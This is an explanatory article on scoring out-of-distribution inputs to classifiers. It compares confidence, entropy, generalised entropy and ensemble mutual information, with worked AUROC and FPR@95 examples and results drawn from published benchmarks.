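# Confidence, Entropy and Mutual Information as Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Classifiers

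## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model does not come from the kind of data it was trained on. It matters for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, because they assign every input to one of those classes. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, and may give that label a high probability.

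One way to detect OOD inputs with little computation is to calculate a score from the classifier's own output and flag inputs with suspicious scores. Three common scores are confidence (the highest class probability), entropy (how widely the predicted probabilities spread over the classes) and mutual information (how much several versions of the same model disagree). They measure different things, so the same change in training can look more useful under one score than under another.

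### From logits to class probabilities

The last layer of a classifier outputs one real number per class, the logit of that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Logits of 3 for cat and 1 for dog give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12; with a cat logit of 5, the cat probability climbs to 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blamed this fast-growing exponential for much of the high confidence that classifiers show on nonsense. When they fed images of random noise to a network that had learned handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%.

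Training usually minimises cross-entropy. For one training example, the loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.13 when $p_y$ is 0.88, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when a confident error leaves only 0.01 for the correct class. Confident errors are therefore penalised heavily. When indistinguishable images have different labels, the average loss is lowest if the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies. For example, if 70% of these images are labelled "cat", the best cat probability is 0.7.

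Every term in that average belongs to a training input with a known class, so the classifier's output on the aeroplane doesn't affect the loss. The aeroplane's logits are a by-product of whatever weights fit the cats and dogs, and softmax then divides all the probability between cat and dog because there is no "neither" class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that the classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that happens to contain the features separating cats from dogs, though it looks like neither. Detection from a classifier's output can still work, and often does, as a side effect of learning the known classes.

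### What counts as out-of-distribution

In the simplest definition, an input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and OOD if it comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for OOD detection, uses a stricter definition, in which nearly all the probability of the OOD distribution must lie where the ID distribution has almost none. Its example is a picture of a car in a task about animals, because a car image labelled "car" has zero probability in the animal data.

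The test distribution can differ from the training distribution in two ways that call for opposite responses. Semantic shift means new classes, like the aeroplane shown to the cat-dog network. Covariate shift means known classes with a changed appearance, such as a blurry photograph of a dog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines both formally. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes while the probability of each label given the image stays fixed. Under semantic shift, the training and test labels do not overlap. By the usual convention, only inputs from new classes are OOD. The blurry photograph still shows a dog, so a classifier should be able to handle it, as *COOkeD* (2025) explains.

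Some researchers depart from that convention and count an image as ID if the model classifies it correctly and as OOD otherwise. This turns the task into error detection, so a misclassified image of a dog counts as OOD. Zhang and colleagues keep the convention but also run a "full-spectrum" test, in which images with changed appearance count as ID. The test was a serious challenge for every method they tried. Most detectors therefore respond to blur and unusual lighting as well as to new classes.

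Researchers divide inputs from new classes into near-OOD and far-OOD. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD because the class is new but the image is still an ordinary photograph of one object. A handwritten digit is far-OOD because the image also looks different from the training photographs. Zhang and colleagues draw their near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 from two other collections of object photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and their far-OOD images from digits, textures and scenes. They discarded 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene collection Places365 because the content overlapped with known classes.

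The line between near- and far-OOD is less firm than the names suggest, and distance from the training classes seems to be a matter of degree. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort the OOD sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how hard they were to detect. Near-OOD is therefore harder by definition on that benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead graded subsets of a larger ImageNet collection by the size of the semantic shift. Most methods gained nearly 40% in AUROC, the ranking measure defined below, between the smallest shift and the largest.

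### A score, a threshold and two measures

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$, computed for each input, and a threshold $\lambda$. If higher scores mean "more OOD-like", the detector rejects $x$ as OOD when $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and accepts it as ID otherwise. Low confidence indicates OOD, so a detector that uses confidence must flip either the sign of the score or the inequality. A stricter threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more ID ones.

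An invented example shows how researchers measure the result. Suppose a classifier processes 20 ID inputs and returns these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.45

It also processes five OOD inputs:

| Confidence of the OOD input | ID inputs with higher confidence, out of 20 | Accepted as ID at a threshold of 0.61? |
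|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 10 | yes |
| 0.70 | 17 | yes |
| 0.58 | 19 | no |
| 0.50 | 19 | no |
| 0.40 | 20 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input. There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs here, and the OOD input has the lower confidence in 10 + 17 + 19 + 19 + 20 = 85 of them, so the AUROC is 85%. Tied pairs would count half. A score that ignores the input gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. The curve in the name plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected as the threshold moves across its whole range, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

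FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. For a finite list, *EulerLoRA* (2026) takes the lowest share among all thresholds that keep at least 95% of the ID inputs. Keeping 19 of the 20 ID inputs means accepting every input with a confidence of 0.61 or more. Two of the five OOD inputs then pass, so FPR@95 is 40%. Keeping all 20 would lower the threshold to 0.45 and let through four of the five OOD inputs. The jump is so large because the list is so short, but FPR@95 also depends on the few least confident ID inputs in large tests.

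The name FPR@95 is ambiguous because papers disagree on which class is positive. "False positive rate at 95% true positive rate" fits the definition above only if ID is the positive class, as it is in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017). Zhang and colleagues make OOD the positive class, and so does *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark that nonetheless sets its threshold by 95% of the ID data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes that some studies fix the share of OOD inputs caught at 95% and report the share of ID inputs lost. On the toy list, that means catching all five OOD inputs, which also rejects every ID input scoring below 0.89. The resulting rate is 50%, compared with 40% under the other reading. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC avoids this problem because its value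 stays the same if the two classes are swapped and the scores negated.

A detector with a high AUROC can still accept many OOD inputs. In 2017 tests by Liang and colleagues, plain confidence on a CIFAR-10 network reached 95.3% AUROC against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, but it still accepted 34.7% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD, that threshold produces about 50 false alarms per thousand inputs and at most one true alarm.

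A classifier can label ID inputs accurately and still fail to detect OOD ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* includes a synthetic test on networks of linked nodes, some of which belong to unseen classes. In one setting, the classifier labelled 98.4% of the ID nodes correctly, but its confidence separated ID from OOD nodes with an AUROC of only 61.0%, and 89.0% of the OOD nodes passed the 95% threshold. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A detector that measured distances between the network's internal features scored 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

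### Only the order counts

The AUROC calculation above used the confidences only to decide which of two was lower, so squaring them all, taking their logarithms or multiplying them by a hundred would leave the same 85 pairs correctly ordered. Any strictly increasing transformation leaves the AUROC unchanged. The teaching slides of SLDS LMU, a statistics and machine-learning group in Munich, make this point by calling the measure rank-based. FPR@95 is also unchanged, because its threshold moves with the ID scores.

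AUROC depends only on how scores rank inputs, so a score can be badly wrong as a probability and still detect well. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, a digit classifier gave noise images an average confidence of 91%, far too high for images containing no digit. But real digits usually scored higher, and the AUROC was 90%. For the same reason, a training method that lowers all confidences while preserving their order does not improve detection.

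Rescaling the logits is different because it happens before softmax and can change how inputs rank by confidence. Take three classes, input A with logits (4, 3, −10) and input B with logits (4, 2, 2). Softmax gives A a confidence of 0.73 and B 0.79. If all the logits are divided by 10, the confidences become 0.46 and 0.38, so A now ranks higher. Liang and colleagues built their ODIN detector on this effect. They divided the logits by a constant called the temperature, set as high as 1,000, and also shifted each image slightly in the direction that raises its confidence. Together the two steps cut the 34.7% above to 4.3%.

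### Several predictions for one input

An ordinary trained network returns the same probabilities each time it receives the same image, so measuring disagreement requires several plausible versions of the model. In Bayesian statistics, these versions are different settings of the weights, some more probable than others given the training data. The distribution over these settings is called the posterior. It can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so it has to be approximated. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the approximations, three of which matter most here.

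To build an ensemble, one trains the same architecture several times, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of training data. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues, 2021) explains that these random choices lead training to different solutions, so the models can differ considerably on single inputs even when they learned from the same data. An ensemble of five models gives five predictions for each input and takes five times as much computation to train as one model.

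Test-time dropout needs only one trained network. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. It is normally turned off for prediction. If it is left on, each pass of the same image uses a different subset of units and gives a somewhat different prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Gal and Ghahramani (2016) with interpreting this as approximate Bayesian inference.

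The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It places a Gaussian over the weights, centred on their trained values. The curvature of the loss around that point sets the Gaussian's width, making it narrower in directions where the loss rises more steeply. Each draw from the Gaussian is a complete set of weights with its own prediction. In practice, most users apply the approximation only to the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed. Some variants compute the averaged prediction with a formula instead of drawing weights, which is faster but leaves no separate predictions to compare.

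"Posterior samples" is a convenient name for the versions that all three methods produce, though ensemble members are samples from a training procedure more than from any explicitly defined posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg rate separately trained full networks highest because they can reach quite different regions of low loss, while dropout and Laplace vary the weights around a single solution. Low disagreement may therefore reflect the method that produced the samples as much as the input.

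### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if we knew the true class probabilities. For example, the loop of a handwritten digit may not quite close, so that half of all readers call it a 4 and half a 9. The correct prediction is an even split, and more training data would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the true class probabilities, and more data could reduce it. The standard example is an unfamiliar object. Gawlikowski and colleagues describe a network that is trained on cats and dogs and then given a picture of a bird. Even if the picture is sharp, the training data contained no birds, so several versions of the network that fit the cats and dogs equally well could label the bird quite differently.

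The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the information available. Gawlikowski and colleagues mention a city and a forest that produce similar temperature readings. A classifier that sees only the temperature cannot tell them apart however long it trains, but one with a camera image could. The 4-or-9 might likewise be clearly a 9 in a sharper scan. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and inputs and as epistemic under another. The split is also hard to apply to the bird, because a network whose only classes are cat and dog has no true class probabilities to learn for it.

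## Confidence and entropy: two readings of one prediction

Confidence and entropy each reduce a classifier's $K$ class probabilities for an input to a single number. Confidence is the largest of them:

$$\text{conf}(p) = \max_k p_k$$

It ranges from $1/K$, when all classes are equally likely, to 1. Entropy uses every probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats and ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\ln K$, when all classes are equally likely. If class $k$ is correct, $-\ln p_k$ is the cross-entropy loss on this input. Entropy is the average of these losses, weighted by the network's own probabilities, so it is the expected loss if those probabilities are right. High entropy, like low confidence, indicates an OOD input.

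### The 2016 baseline

Researchers used the highest probability to reject doubtful classifications before OOD detection was a field. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) cites papers from 1995 and 2000 for this practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel made it the standard baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They took ordinary classifiers, with no extra training for detection, and ranked test inputs by confidence.

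The results depended heavily on the task. Confidence separated CIFAR-10 photographs from scene photographs with an AUROC of 95%. For a text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics, the AUROC was only 75% against five topics left out of training. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it was 80% against tweets and 61% against weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper text. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still "nontrivial to surpass".

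Hendrycks and Gimpel mention in a footnote that they also tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the prediction from the uniform distribution as a score. It measures how far the prediction is from giving every class the same probability. This divergence equals $\ln K - H(p)$, so it ranks inputs in the reverse order of entropy. Its detection results correlated highly with those of confidence.

### Two classes and more than two

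With two classes, the two scores cannot disagree. If the likelier class has probability $c$, the other must have $1-c$, and the entropy is

$$h(c) = -c \ln c - (1-c)\ln(1-c)$$

The entropy falls as $c$ rises from 0.5 to 1, because its slope, $\ln\frac{1-c}{c}$, is negative between those values. Of any two inputs to the cat-dog network, the one with lower confidence therefore has higher entropy, so both scores give the same AUROC and FPR@95 on any test.

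With three or more classes, $c$ no longer fixes the whole prediction, because the remaining $1-c$ can fall on one other class or spread over several. Entropy then splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(p) = h(c) + (1-c)\,H(q)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution over the other classes, rescaled to add up to one. The first part depends only on confidence. The second measures how widely the remaining probability spreads, multiplied by how much of it there is. Two predictions over five classes show how this can reverse the order:

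| Prediction | Confidence | $h(c)$ | $(1-c)\,H(q)$ | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| B: (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.555 | 1.228 |

Prediction A splits its probability evenly between two of the five classes and gives the other three none. Prediction B puts most of its probability on one class but leaves some on each of the others. A is the more uncertain prediction when measured by confidence, but B is more uncertain when measured by entropy, with 1.23 nats against 0.69 for A.

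With more classes, such reversals are possible for more pairs of inputs. Suppose one input has a confidence of 0.7 and the remaining 0.3 on one other class, which gives an entropy of 0.61. A second input has a confidence of 0.9. With ten classes, its entropy is at most 0.54, so both scores rank the first input as more uncertain. With a thousand classes, its entropy can reach 1.02, so the two scores may disagree.

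### What the lower-ranked classes add

Entropy has an advantage over confidence when difficult known inputs produce predictions like A and unfamiliar inputs produce predictions like B. For example, A could come from a photograph of a dog that might belong to either of two breeds, and B from an object that resembles none of the five classes. Entropy would rank this pair correctly and confidence would not. But this pattern isn't guaranteed, because an unknown animal that looks like a cross between two known breeds could also produce A. The lower entropy of A would then make the animal seem more familiar than a known input that produces B.

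The lower-ranked probabilities are also less reliable than the top one, because the cross-entropy loss on a training example depends only on the probability of the correct class, not on how the network divides the rest among the wrong classes. In a classifier with a thousand classes, most of the probabilities are tiny, and differences among them may be mostly noise.

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, tried to use small probabilities without adding up all this noise. GEN stands for generalised entropy. It replaces $-p\ln p$ with a different function and keeps only the $M$ largest probabilities:

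$$G_\gamma(p) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,\bigl(1-p_{(m)}\bigr)^{\gamma}$$

The subscript $(m)$ marks the $m$-th largest probability, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.1$ and, for the thousand classes of ImageNet, $M = 100$. They argue that training with common losses pushes a classifier to put all the probability on one class. Predictions for inputs close to the training data should therefore be near that extreme, and even a small departure from it suggests that the input may be out of distribution. A small $\gamma$ makes the function very steep near 0 and 1, which amplifies such departures.

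The same steepness amplifies noise. A class with a probability of one in a million adds 0.25 to GEN, compared with 0.87 for a class with a probability of 0.5. The same two classes add 0.000014 and 0.35 to Shannon entropy. Nine hundred one-in-a-million classes together hold less than 0.1% of the probability. They would add 0.012 to Shannon entropy but 226 to GEN if it summed over all classes, so GEN needs the cut-off. Liu and colleagues found that using about 10% of the classes was enough, and that ignoring the lowest logits also improved some other scores.

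### Direct comparisons

Liu and colleagues compared the three scores on six ImageNet classifiers. BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D are convolutional networks, which build up an image's features from small local filters. ViT, DeiT and Swin are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The table shows percentages averaged over four OOD collections.

| Classifier | AUROC: confidence | AUROC: entropy | AUROC: GEN | FPR@95: confidence | FPR@95: entropy | FPR@95: GEN |
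|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 76.97 | 78.61 | 80.00 | 78.69 | 80.94 | 81.00 |
| RepVGG | 78.02 | 79.01 | 81.33 | 70.83 | 71.81 | 66.00 |
| ResNet-50-D | 77.99 | 78.82 | 82.75 | 68.10 | 66.41 | 62.08 |
| ViT | 89.33 | 91.91 | 94.31 | 41.89 | 30.41 | 26.14 |
| DeiT | 79.44 | 80.61 | 84.61 | 66.22 | 61.78 | 59.68 |
| Swin | 87.58 | 89.60 | 91.46 | 43.36 | 34.40 | 32.28 |

Entropy had a higher AUROC than confidence on all six models, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, and GEN's was another 1.4 to 4.0 points higher. The FPR@95 results were less consistent. Entropy's FPR@95 was more than 11 points lower than confidence's on ViT, but slightly higher on BiT and RepVGG.

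These gains probably overstate entropy's general advantage. One of the four collections, ImageNet-O, consists of images that its creators selected because a ResNet-50 failed to detect them by confidence. Galil and colleagues criticise it as strongly biased for that reason. Liu and colleagues break down the results for two classifiers, BiT and Swin, in which entropy gained about 3.3 points on ImageNet-O and 0.8 to 1.8 on each of the other collections. In their overview of methods, they also write Shannon entropy as a sum over the top $M$ classes, so the entropy column may describe a truncated version. For GEN, they acknowledge that the usual practice of evaluating directly on the test collections is unsuitable for real applications. On two further collections, GEN's lead over comparable methods was about 1%.

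Galil and colleagues compared confidence and entropy on a much larger scale, with 525 ImageNet classifiers and a test tailored to each. They took classes from the larger ImageNet-21k collection and removed those that overlapped with the thousand classes the classifier already knew. For instance, they excluded "bear" because "brown bear" is a known class. They then sorted the remaining classes by the classifier's average confidence on 150 images of each, and formed eleven levels of difficulty with a thousand classes each. They used another 50 images per class for the test.

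For entropy, they repeated the procedure but sorted by entropy, because entropy would have had an unfair advantage on classes selected for being hard under confidence. Entropy improved detection over confidence in most cases, and the median gain was positive at all eleven levels except 7, 8 and 9, which are towards the hard end. The paper shows the size of the gains only in a plot. Because of the separate sorting, the two scores were tested on different images at the same level, so the gains do not measure the effect of switching scores on a fixed set of OOD images.

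In the same study, part of the apparent benefit of test-time dropout came from using entropy instead of confidence as the score. Galil and colleagues applied dropout to some networks, with 30 passes per image, and computed the entropy of the averaged prediction. This detected OOD inputs better than the confidence of one ordinary pass, but at most levels it was only slightly better than the entropy of one ordinary pass.

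Using entropy instead of confidence made little difference in a study of semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested networks trained on daytime street scenes from European cities. Their OOD images came from Indian streets and from driving in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and their score for an image was the average confidence over its pixels. They report similar results with entropy in a footnote, but it belongs to their test of error detection, so it is weak evidence about OOD detection. The OOD images also showed covariate shift, with the same 19 classes as the training images.

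Entropy's advantage over confidence may depend on how concentrated the predictions are. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports gains from replacing confidence with entropy on ordinarily trained networks. A 2020 follow-up with the same title concludes that entropy does not significantly beat confidence on such networks, because their predictions are overconfident. It reports a significant improvement only on networks trained with a loss that keeps the predicted distributions spread out. The formula for entropy may explain this. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.6, the spread of the remaining probability can add as much as 131% of $h(c)$ to the entropy. With a confidence of 0.999, it can add at most 28%, so entropy follows confidence more closely.

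*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes a new training loss, reports AUROC for both scores on CIFAR-10 networks trained in six ways. Entropy again scored slightly higher, in all twelve comparisons, by 0.15 to 0.24 points against CIFAR-100 and by 0.24 to 0.54 against SVHN, a collection of photographed digits. These gains are smaller than those on ImageNet, as expected with ten classes instead of a thousand, though the networks and OOD images also differ.

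Retraining with a different random seed changed the results far more than switching between the two scores. With ordinary cross-entropy, the AUROC of entropy against SVHN had a standard deviation of 3.43 points across seeds. In some runs the network labelled digits as CIFAR-10 objects with high confidence. Entropy did not help in those runs, because a prediction with nearly all its probability on one class also has low entropy.

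### Ambiguous inputs and unknown inputs

Confidence and entropy depend only on the predicted probabilities, so two inputs with the same probabilities get the same scores. A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should get a probability of 0.5 for each. A letter from an unfamiliar alphabet could get the same prediction from the same network. Both inputs then have a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats, and no threshold on either score can separate them. GEN and combinations of these scores can't separate them either. The uncertainty about the digit is aleatoric, while the letter is unlike the training data, but a single prediction isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

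The averages reported by Hendrycks and Gimpel show this overlap. Their digit network's confidence averaged 86% both on the digits it misclassified and on handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of other alphabets. Their CIFAR-10 network was more confident on its own errors, at 80%, than on photographs of scenes, at 72%. The overlap suits their proposal to use confidence to detect both errors and OOD inputs, but it is a problem for anyone who needs to know which of the two has occurred, for example to decide whether to ask a second reader or to collect data on a new class.

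An unknown input can also look like a clear example of a known class. ImageNet includes the monarch butterfly but not the viceroy, a species that differs visibly by one black line across its hindwing. Every model that Galil and colleagues studied labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs. When such a prediction is confident, neither score distinguishes the viceroy from an ordinary monarch.

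Softmax also discards information that might help. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so neither score can reflect the overall level of the logits. In tests by Liu and colleagues, several scores computed directly from the logits had a slightly higher AUROC on ViT than GEN did. Galil and colleagues found that replacing confidence with the highest logit improved their best model, a large ViT, by 10.6%, but made most models worse.

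*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) supports the view that predicted probabilities are better suited to finding errors than to finding unfamiliar inputs. The benchmark ranked many scores on four image collections, using convolutional networks and vision transformers. Simple scores based on probabilities dominated the detection of misclassified images on both kinds of network, but other scores led in detecting OOD inputs. On fine-tuned transformers, these were mainly scores that measure how poorly the typical directions of the training data reconstruct an input's internal features.

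## Mutual information: disagreement between several predictions

One network made the same prediction for the digit that could be a 4 or a 9 and the letter from an unfamiliar alphabet, so no score computed from that prediction alone could separate them. A second network may help. Suppose both networks in a two-member ensemble were trained on many digits with ambiguous loops, so each gives the digit a probability of 0.5 for "4" and 0.5 for "9". Neither was trained on any letters like this one, and the first happens to give the letter a probability of 0.9 for "4", while the second gives it 0.9 for "9".

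| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Confidence | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Letter | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Confidence and predictive entropy depend only on the average prediction, so they are the same for both images. The average entropy of the individual networks is lower for the letter, because each network gives a fairly confident prediction for it. Mutual information (MI) is the predictive entropy minus this average entropy. It is zero for the digit and 0.37 nats for the letter.

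### Three forms of one quantity

Let $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ be the predictions of $M$ versions of the model for one input, and $\bar p$ their average. The first form of MI is the subtraction in the table:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)$$

The second form measures how far each prediction lies from the average. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln (p_k/q_k)$, which is zero if $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. The mean divergence from the average is

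$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}\bigl(p^{(m)}\,\|\,\bar p\bigr) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p^{(m)}_k \ln p^{(m)}_k - \sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

The last term has $\bar p_k$ in front of the logarithm because the average of $p^{(m)}_k$ over the versions is $\bar p_k$. The right-hand side is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy, which is MI. For the letter, each network's divergence from (0.5, 0.5) is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.368$. This form shows that MI is never negative and is zero only if all the predictions are identical. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) notes that MI for a finite ensemble is also called the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

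The third form measures how much the label would teach us about the model. Suppose one of the two networks is right about the letter, but we don't know which. Our uncertainty about this is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. Then we learn that the label is "4". The first network gave that label a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1, so by Bayes' rule the first is now right with probability 0.9. Our uncertainty has fallen to 0.325 nats, and it would have fallen by the same amount if the label had been "9". The label therefore gives us 0.368 nats of information about the model. A label for the digit would give us none, because both networks gave it the same probability.

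The agreement between the forms is not an accident of this example. If $p(m,k) = p^{(m)}_k / M$ is the joint probability of version $m$ and label $k$, then

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{m,k} p(m,k) \ln \frac{p(m,k)}{p(m)\,p(k)}$$

with $p(m) = 1/M$ and $p(k) = \bar p_k$. Versions and labels play the same role in this expression. What the version tells us about the label is therefore equal to what the label tells us about the version. The same holds for a full posterior over the weights, with averages over the posterior in place of the sums over $m$.

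Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this symmetry to simplify a computation in active learning, where a program chooses which inputs a person should label next. The most useful label is the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the parameters the most. Computing that reduction directly means updating the posterior for every candidate input and every possible label, and estimating entropies in a space with as many dimensions as there are parameters. The first form needs only the current posterior and entropies over the labels. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it picks inputs for which individual parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions. They contrast it with choosing inputs by predictive entropy, which can keep requesting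 labels near the boundary between two classes, where the labels are noisy anyway.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, started from the prediction instead. They took predictive entropy as the total uncertainty and average entropy as its aleatoric part, which leaves MI as the epistemic part. They tested this on networks that predict numbers. In one test, the noise varied with the input, and the training inputs formed three clusters with few points in between. The epistemic part was high where data were scarce, while the total uncertainty did not single out those regions. But MI doesn't depend only on how scarce the data are. In a simulated system with random movements, the epistemic part peaked in one corner although data were scarcest in another, because the behaviour in the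 first corner was harder to learn.

Calling MI "epistemic uncertainty" adds an interpretation to the mathematics, and Wimmer and colleagues dispute that interpretation. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats MI as an imperfect estimator of other quantities.

### How large MI can be

The average entropy is never negative, so MI can't exceed the predictive entropy. The two are equal when every version puts all its probability on a single class. Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered slightly so that a network confidently mislabels them. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that the alteration tends to lower the predictive entropy, and a low predictive entropy guarantees a low MI. The same problem arises with an unaltered image of a viceroy butterfly if every network in an ensemble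 labels it a monarch with a probability near 1, because both scores are then close to zero.

A second limit on MI, $\ln M$ for $M$ equally weighted versions, follows from the third form. Before we see the label, our uncertainty about which version is right is $\ln M$, and the label can't remove more than that. For two versions the limit is $\ln 2$, or 1 bit. *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016), an astronomy paper, derives this case in the same way, from the MI between a draw from a mixture and an indicator of its source. Equal weights are not very restrictive, because a version that should count double can be entered twice. *DISCO* (2025), a method for testing models on fewer examples, makes this argument for its own use of MI.

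The mutual information of a five-member ensemble is at most ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, whether there are ten classes or a thousand. It reaches this maximum when each member is certain of a different class. With a thousand classes, predictive entropy can reach 6.91 nats, but anything above 1.61 must come from the average entropy of the members' predictions.

### What few samples do to the estimate

MI is meant to describe the whole posterior, but in practice researchers compute it from a few samples. Wimmer and colleagues say that an ensemble usually contains five to ten neural networks. They expect such small ensembles to miss parts of the posterior, and they expect this to reduce the accuracy of the epistemic estimate most.

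The error tends to make MI too low. Suppose half of all plausible networks give the letter probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the other half give it (0.1, 0.9). Every network has an entropy of 0.325, so the average entropy is right for any sample. The predictive entropy is right only if the sample contains equal numbers of both kinds, and otherwise it is too low. If we sample two networks at random, there is a 50% chance that both are of the same kind, which gives an MI of zero.

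| Networks sampled | Mean estimate of MI (nats) | Chance that the estimate is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| All | 0.37 | 0% |

In general, when the predictions differ only slightly, the MI estimated from $M$ independent samples averages about $(M-1)/M$ of its true value. This underestimate alone would do little harm to OOD detection, since shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. The scatter of the estimates around their mean does more harm. With two networks, half of all inputs like the letter would score the same as the digit.

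The number of samples needed probably depends on the task. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) varied the size of an ensemble on multiple-choice questions and found that four models estimated epistemic uncertainty about as well as ten. The aleatoric estimate needed more models to level off. This is encouraging for small ensembles, but the experiment covered only one task and did not test OOD detection.

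Extra passes with test-time dropout take little compute and reduce the sampling error, but they can't reveal disagreement that the approximation leaves out. Even exact samples from a posterior would depend on the assumptions behind it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states that MI is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified, meaning roughly that the assumed model correctly describes the data.

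### Confidence, entropy and MI in one family

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive confidence, entropy and MI from one construction, in which the only choice is a loss function.

Let $\ell(q, y)$ be the loss from predicting the distribution $q$ when the label turns out to be $y$. If the labels really follow a distribution $p$, the expected loss is

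$$L(q, p) = \sum_k p_k\, \ell(q, k)$$

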